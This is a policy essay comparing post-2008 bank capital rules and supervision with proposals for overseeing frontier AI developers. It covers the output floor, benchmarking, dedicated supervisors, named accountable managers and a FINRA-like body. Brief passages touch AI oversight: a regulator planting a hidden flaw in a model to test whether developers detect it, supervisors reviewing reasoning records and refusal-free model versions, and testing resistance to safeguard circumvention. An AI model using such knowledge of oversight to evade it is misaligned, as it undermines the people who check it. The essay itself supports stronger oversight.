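After 2008, bank regulators kept relying on banks' own judgment about risk, but they limited how much could depend on it and tried to make it easier to challenge. Some of these changes would be simpler to make in AI than in banking because there are few frontier developers, but others depend on measurements that don't yet exist for AI.

### Limits that a bank's model cannot move

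Basel III set a minimum leverage ratio of 3%. The ratio divides a bank's Tier 1 capital by its total exposures, mainly its assets, without weighting them by risk. The output floor, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, limits how far a bank's own models can lower its risk-weighted assets. The bank calculates these assets with its models and again with the regulators' standard weights, and the total it uses must be at least 72.5% of the standard figure.

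Take the £100,000 mortgage again, with an estimated PD of 0.5% and an LGD of 15%. Suppose its standard risk weight is 35% and the bank makes only loans like this one.

| Basis | Risk weight | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's model alone | 11.7% | £935 |
| The model with the output floor | 25.4% (72.5% of 35%) | £2,030 |
| A 3% leverage ratio | Not used | £3,000 |

In the earlier example, falling house prices cost the bank about £2,020 for every £100,000 lent, more than twice the capital its model required. The floor would have barely covered that loss.

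The floor also reduces what a bank gains from an optimistic estimate. Cutting the PD estimate from 1% to 0.5% used to save the bank £569, but now saves nothing because both estimates would give a requirement below the £2,030 floor. Cutting the estimate from 2% to 1% now saves £315 instead of £841.

The leverage ratio requires the same £3,000 of capital for a safe loan as for a risky one. A bank for which this is the tightest limit therefore has a reason to choose riskier borrowers, as banks did under Basel I. The output floor has a milder version of this fault, since it makes a bank with accurate models and very safe loans hold extra capital because other banks' models are bad.

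The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's news release *PRA publishes second policy statement on Basel 3.1* (2024) estimated that the package containing the floor would raise major UK firms' Tier 1 requirements by less than 1% from January 2030. Such a small increase could mean that the floor offers protection at little cost, or that it will rarely change anything. No severe crisis has tested the full floor yet, so it is too early to tell which.

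| | Leverage ratio, late 2026 | Output floor, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 3.25% for the largest banks, leaving out their deposits at the central bank | Starts on 1 January 2027 and reaches 72.5% in 2030 |
| EU | 3% | Began in 2025 at 50% and reaches 72.5% in 2030 |
| US | 3% for the largest banks, plus an extra margin that regulators reduced in 2025 | None, but a proposal would end the use of banks' own models for lending |

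American regulators have gone furthest in limiting banks' use of their own risk models. The largest US banks already calculate their capital requirement with both internal models and the standard method, and must meet the stricter result, so a model can't lower the requirement below the standard figure. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the agencies proposed in March 2026 that banks with at least $700 billion of assets use a single calculation that excludes the approaches relying on internal models. Gayed (2026) reports in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* that the Federal Reserve's board scheduled its vote on the final rules for 10 December 2026.

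Regulators have no agreed measure of total AI risk on which to set a floor, but they could set a floor for safeguards, such as a filter for requests about biological weapons and a set level of protection against theft of the model. Good test results would let a developer reduce its safeguards only to that floor, so the developer would gain less from an optimistic test.

The regulator would also have to decide which models the minimum covers, using a measure that developers don't estimate themselves. Computing power is the usual candidate. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would use it for now, but accepts that it measures the scale of training and not what a model can do. He wants a capability test to replace it eventually. Such a test would be more accurate, but it would also bring back the kind of judgment that a fixed limit is meant to avoid.

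### The same borrowers for every bank

Regulators can also give every bank the same list of borrowers or trades and compare the banks' risk estimates, as the Basel Committee did in 2013. The EU requires banks with approved models to take part in such an exercise every year. If one bank's estimates are far below the rest, its supervisor can question that bank first.

Such a comparison detects disagreement between firms, so it can miss an error they share. Suppose five banks estimate the default probability of one group of companies at 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.5% and 0.6%. The supervisor challenges the lowest estimate, and that bank raises it to 0.4%. If the true rate is 1.5%, all five estimates are still less than half of it, but they look more reliable because they are closer together. A cautious bank may even lower its estimate to avoid standing out.

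Tests on hypothetical portfolios are also better at measuring a bank's skill than its honesty. The results do not affect the bank's capital requirement, so the bank has no reason to understate risk. To detect bias that comes from incentives, a supervisor has to compare estimates for real loans, as Behn and colleagues did in Germany.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026) confirms that Britain is dropping its standing benchmarking requirement by deleting that part of the authority's rulebook. The authority had proposed the deletion among "low impact amendments". It can still demand information under its general powers, but it now has to decide to use them.

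In its annual stress test, the Federal Reserve uses its own models to calculate every large bank's losses in the same hypothetical recession, so the results don't depend on banks estimating those losses honestly. Banks have long complained that they can't see how the models work and that the results jump from year to year. On 30 September 2026, the board voted 6–1 to seek public comment on the models and scenarios every year and to average results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Disclosing more about the models should expose mistakes in them, but it also helps banks find assets whose risk the models understate.

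The AI equivalent of a common portfolio would be a common model. A regulator could choose an older model that anybody can download and ask each developer to classify it under its own safety framework. If one company placed the model above its threshold for biological weapons and another placed it well below, the regulator would learn how much their thresholds differ without seeing any trade secrets. The regulator could also train a model with a hidden flaw and see which companies find it. Unlike the exercise with the banks' portfolios, this test would have a right answer.

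It would still be an exercise with no product launch at stake. Outsiders would come closest to matching the German study by repeating a developer's tests on a model it is about to release and comparing their conclusion with the developer's.

### Supervisors with time and authority

The FSA's core team for RBS had fewer than ten people. By 2014 the Federal Reserve had assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest US bank holding companies, according to the essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*. These teams spend most of their time on reports that banks send daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly. They also meet managers regularly and ask questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

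The essay reports that the Federal Reserve still checks first whether a bank has strong processes for managing risk, and examines the underlying data only on important questions or when it doubts what the bank has provided. The FSA also started with processes, but at RBS it did little to examine the data behind them. A larger supervisory team helps only if it also examines that data.

The bank failures of March 2023 showed that this can still go wrong. Silicon Valley Bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and its depositors could withdraw their money at once. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, recalls that the authorities needed extraordinary measures over a single weekend to stop the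 panic from spreading. The title of an article he cites, *How US Bank Regulation Failed SVB and Its Supervisors*, puts part of the blame on the rules. Silicon Valley Bank was not one of the eight banks with the largest teams, so its failure is only limited evidence against large teams.

Intensive supervision is expensive and unpopular with banks. American Affairs quotes the Bank Policy Institute, which represents the biggest US banks, as saying that more than 5,000 government examiners have taken "operational control of our nation's banks". The institute has an interest in fewer examiners, but a supervisor who reviews every decision a bank makes does start to share responsibility for those decisions.

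The numbers are more favourable for AI. According to the essay, three to six US companies are at the frontier. Six teams of 20 would cost $120 million a year in pay if each member earned $1 million, roughly what Thomas thinks a good AI engineer costs. That is much less than these companies spend on computing, but few governments pay such salaries.

### A named manager

Senior bankers largely escaped penalties after 2008 because the decisions that ruined their banks were collective, and nobody could show which manager was responsible for what. The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016, is meant to make those responsibilities clear in advance. A regulator has to approve each senior manager, who must have a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager for not taking reasonable steps to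 prevent it.

Parliament had originally passed a tougher version that would have required managers to prove they had taken reasonable steps. It removed this reversed burden of proof before the regime had properly started.

Regulators have imposed few penalties under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, formerly TSB's chief information officer, about £82,000 over the bank's botched move to a new computer system. Neither case involved a bank taking too much financial risk. The regime may work mainly by making managers ask more questions before they sign off on decisions, but that effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed after the crisis. It also produces a lot of paperwork, because managers want records in case they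 have to show that they took reasonable steps.

In July 2025 the government and regulators began consulting on a lighter version, and the government said it wanted to halve the burden on firms.

A similar rule would suit AI companies quite well. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate already accepts the remaining risk before a release. The law could require every developer to name that person and hold them accountable if the company ignored contrary evidence. Thomas makes a narrower proposal, in which "safety officers" would sign off evaluations and hold a licence from an outside body that they could take to their next employer. The licence would make it easier for them to refuse to sign off. But if only the safety officer is accountable, a chief executive who overrules one may have little to fear, so the duty must apply to the person who makes the decision.

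### A broad duty with detail beneath it

Britain returned to principles in consumer finance in July 2023, when the Consumer Duty took effect. The Financial Conduct Authority, which took over the FSA's work on firms' conduct, added a twelfth principle, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Under this principle, three general rules require firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover products, price and value, customers' understanding, and customer support. The regulator also published long guidance.

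The Duty goes further than Treating Customers Fairly, which relied on one sentence and a programme around it. Firms must monitor what happens to their customers, and their boards must review the results every year. If a board finds that many customers have bought a product they never use, it must address the problem. As with the earlier programme, it is easier to show that firms have done a lot of work than that customers are better off. The volume of guidance also brings back the problem Black called the communicative paradox.

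This is the layered structure that Black recommended, but the regulators used it to protect retail customers, for whom bad outcomes are common enough to measure. For the soundness of banks, they relied mainly on numerical limits and stress tests. The same division makes sense in AI. A duty to deliver good outcomes could work for harms that appear in complaints and usage data, such as bad medical advice. For a catastrophe that has never happened, a developer has no outcomes to monitor, so checking whether it has met the duty again means checking its procedures.

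### Principles first, then rules

A proposal by Schuett and colleagues, revised in August 2025, would have governments start with duties such as reducing risks "to an acceptable level". Before releasing a new system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Regulators could work permanently in developers' offices, and outside auditors would check whether developers had followed their own policies. Regulators would also build enough expertise to judge these matters themselves. Some requirements, such as what information a developer must report, could be exact from the start, while others would become exact as good practice emerged.

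Their plan depends on seven assumptions, and they accept that more rules might be preferable if the assumptions are wrong.

| Assumption about frontier AI | How it compares with banking |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | True of UBS's mortgage securities, but Northern Rock's funding risk was old and simple |
| Many safety practices are new | A poor match, because supervisors already knew how to examine capital and funding |
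| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Partly true of banks, whose models ranked borrowers well but understated their risk |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Strongly supported by the low estimates of banks short of capital |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | True of model approval, less so of Northern Rock, where the main facts were public |
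| Regulators can assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules | Doubtful |
| Developers can cope with uncertain requirements | Large banks could, though small firms found it harder |

The most important doubtful assumption is Schuett and colleagues' claim that it is much easier to judge whether a safety case is good enough than to specify in advance what every developer should do. This is plausible for a capable reader judging one document, but supervisors who examined banks' models one at a time missed a bias that appeared only when researchers compared many banks. The claim also does not account for whether regulators are willing to act. The FSA could clearly see that RBS was buying ABN AMRO on very little information, but it lacked the will to object. A crude limit can be useful even when a regulator could not have written a good detailed rule.

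They are unsure whether their assumption about incentives favors rules or principles. A company with bad incentives can't be trusted to interpret a principle, but it will also game a rule. Banks chose riskier borrowers under the fixed risk weights of Basel I, then reported lower risks once their own estimates counted. Supervisors could at least check a bank's figures against the fixed weights.

The banking record also gives little reason to expect that regulation will become more rule-based as knowledge grows. The Basel standards became less rule-based between 1988 and 2004, even though banks and supervisors had learned far more about measuring risk. Firms that benefit from discretion will argue for keeping it. A law could counter this by setting a date by which the regulator must turn each principle into a rule or explain publicly why it has not.

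### Bank supervision as a model for AI

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills puts more weight on the people who apply the law than on its wording. He defines supervision as strong powers to gather information combined with discretion to act on it. Legislation would bar a company from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless it submitted to supervision. At first, supervisors would mostly read reports, ask for more, sit in on meetings and spread good practice from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes or in extreme cases revoke a licence.

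His full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets three conditions for giving officials so much discretion: no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim is important enough to justify the risk that officials will misuse their power, and supervision could achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets all three.

Companies use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, including for AI research. Supervisors inside the company could see this use, which gives supervision a clear advantage over checks made at release. The essay on dedicated supervision adds that supervisors would need whatever evidence the developer's own safety team relies on, such as records of a model's written reasoning and versions of the model without the usual refusals. They would probably not need the training algorithms, which are among the most valuable secrets. They could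 inspect the most sensitive material at the company's offices to reduce the risk of theft.

Wills's proposal would have given the SEC the power it lacked over Bear Stearns. It does less about the FSA's problem with RBS. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a hostile post on the blog A Plebe's Site about a similar proposal by two Wharton professors, points out that examiners failed to stop banks such as Signature and First Republic from borrowing short and lending long in 2023. It concludes that experts should advise but not make decisions. A less drastic answer is to combine supervision with a few fixed triggers and require supervisors to explain themselves if they do nothing after a developer sets one off.

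### An industry body with a public supervisor

In 2026, the American debate turned to another financial model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US securities dealers under the SEC's supervision. Google and the head of its AI laboratory, Demis Hassabis, called for an AI version. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering one. By late August a draft executive order had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

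Britain tried something similar in 1986, but the Securities and Investments Board could not order an industry body to change its rules. Thomas's design would address this by letting the public supervisor demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write its own if the industry's response was inadequate. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the industry body's board, as they do at FINRA by 12 to 10, and a charge on computing providers would fund the body, so that no developer could threaten to withhold funding.

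By contrast, Steele (2026), in an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, argues from the experience of finance that such bodies can have a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. ARI similarly wants government to have the final say over standards. It adds that government will have to do the checking itself at first, because there is no established market of independent assessors.

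### Capture, pay and rules fixed too early

Close supervision makes regulators more likely to serve the interests of the firms they oversee, a problem known as capture. Supervisors may hope for a better-paid job at the firm or gradually adopt its staff's point of view. Much of their work is confidential, so outsiders are unlikely to notice.

Wills lists remedies from banking. Regulators can move supervisors to another firm at least every five years, make them wait several years before joining a company they supervised, examine one issue across all firms at once, and appoint someone to argue the opposite case. These measures have drawbacks. Northern Rock suffered because its supervisors changed too often. AI developers replace their models within months, so a researcher who had to stay away from the leading companies for several years after supervising them might find much of their knowledge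 out of date, and many would refuse the job on those terms.

Pay makes recruitment harder still. Thomas argues that Congress doesn't allow civil servants to earn $1 million, which is a practical reason to prefer an industry-funded body. Wills hopes that public service and real decision-making power will attract some people at lower salaries. The UK's AI Security Institute has recruited researchers who have found dangers that developers missed, so Wills may be right for a small organisation.

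Fixed rules reduce the need for expert judgment, but a regulator can choose the wrong ones. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to train models on people's ratings of their answers. This was the standard way to make models refuse harmful requests, but later research suggested that changing a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. A rule naming the older method would have forced companies to keep using it and given them less reason to look for another. A rule that set the required result, such as how well a model must resist attempts to get round its safeguards, would last longer, provided regulators could test whether models met it.

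### Pressure to loosen

The repairs to bank rules have taken so long that support for them has weakened before regulators could finish. Britain planned to introduce the rules that include the output floor in July 2025, then delayed them to January 2026 and again to January 2027. MNI's *BOE* (2025) quotes the Prudential Regulation Authority as saying that the last delay would allow more clarity about American plans. The authority's 2026 policy statement also gives competitiveness and growth as reasons. The new approach to banks' trading models has been delayed until January 2028. In December 2025, the Bank of England also cut its benchmark by one percentage point, to 13%.

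US regulators proposed much stricter capital rules in 2023 and met what the law firm Debevoise (2026) calls "significant backlash". The March 2026 version would instead modestly reduce requirements. According to a Chinese news report, 中财网's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), the cut would be about 5%, whereas an earlier version might have raised requirements by 20%.

Only part of this is forgetfulness. Capital requirements have costs, banks are much stronger than they were in 2007, and the American package removes the models that caused so much trouble. But the arguments about competitiveness resemble those the FSA heard before the crisis, and each country's delay has given the next one a reason to wait.

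An AI regulator would feel this pressure sooner, because a few very large companies and a rivalry with China are already part of the debate. Thomas notes that US presidents can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so he would rely on a private board with long, staggered terms for some protection. The timing is awkward for a plan like that of Schuett and colleagues, which leaves the firmest rules until last. In banking, the last part of the response to 2008, the full output floor, will not take effect in Britain until 2030.
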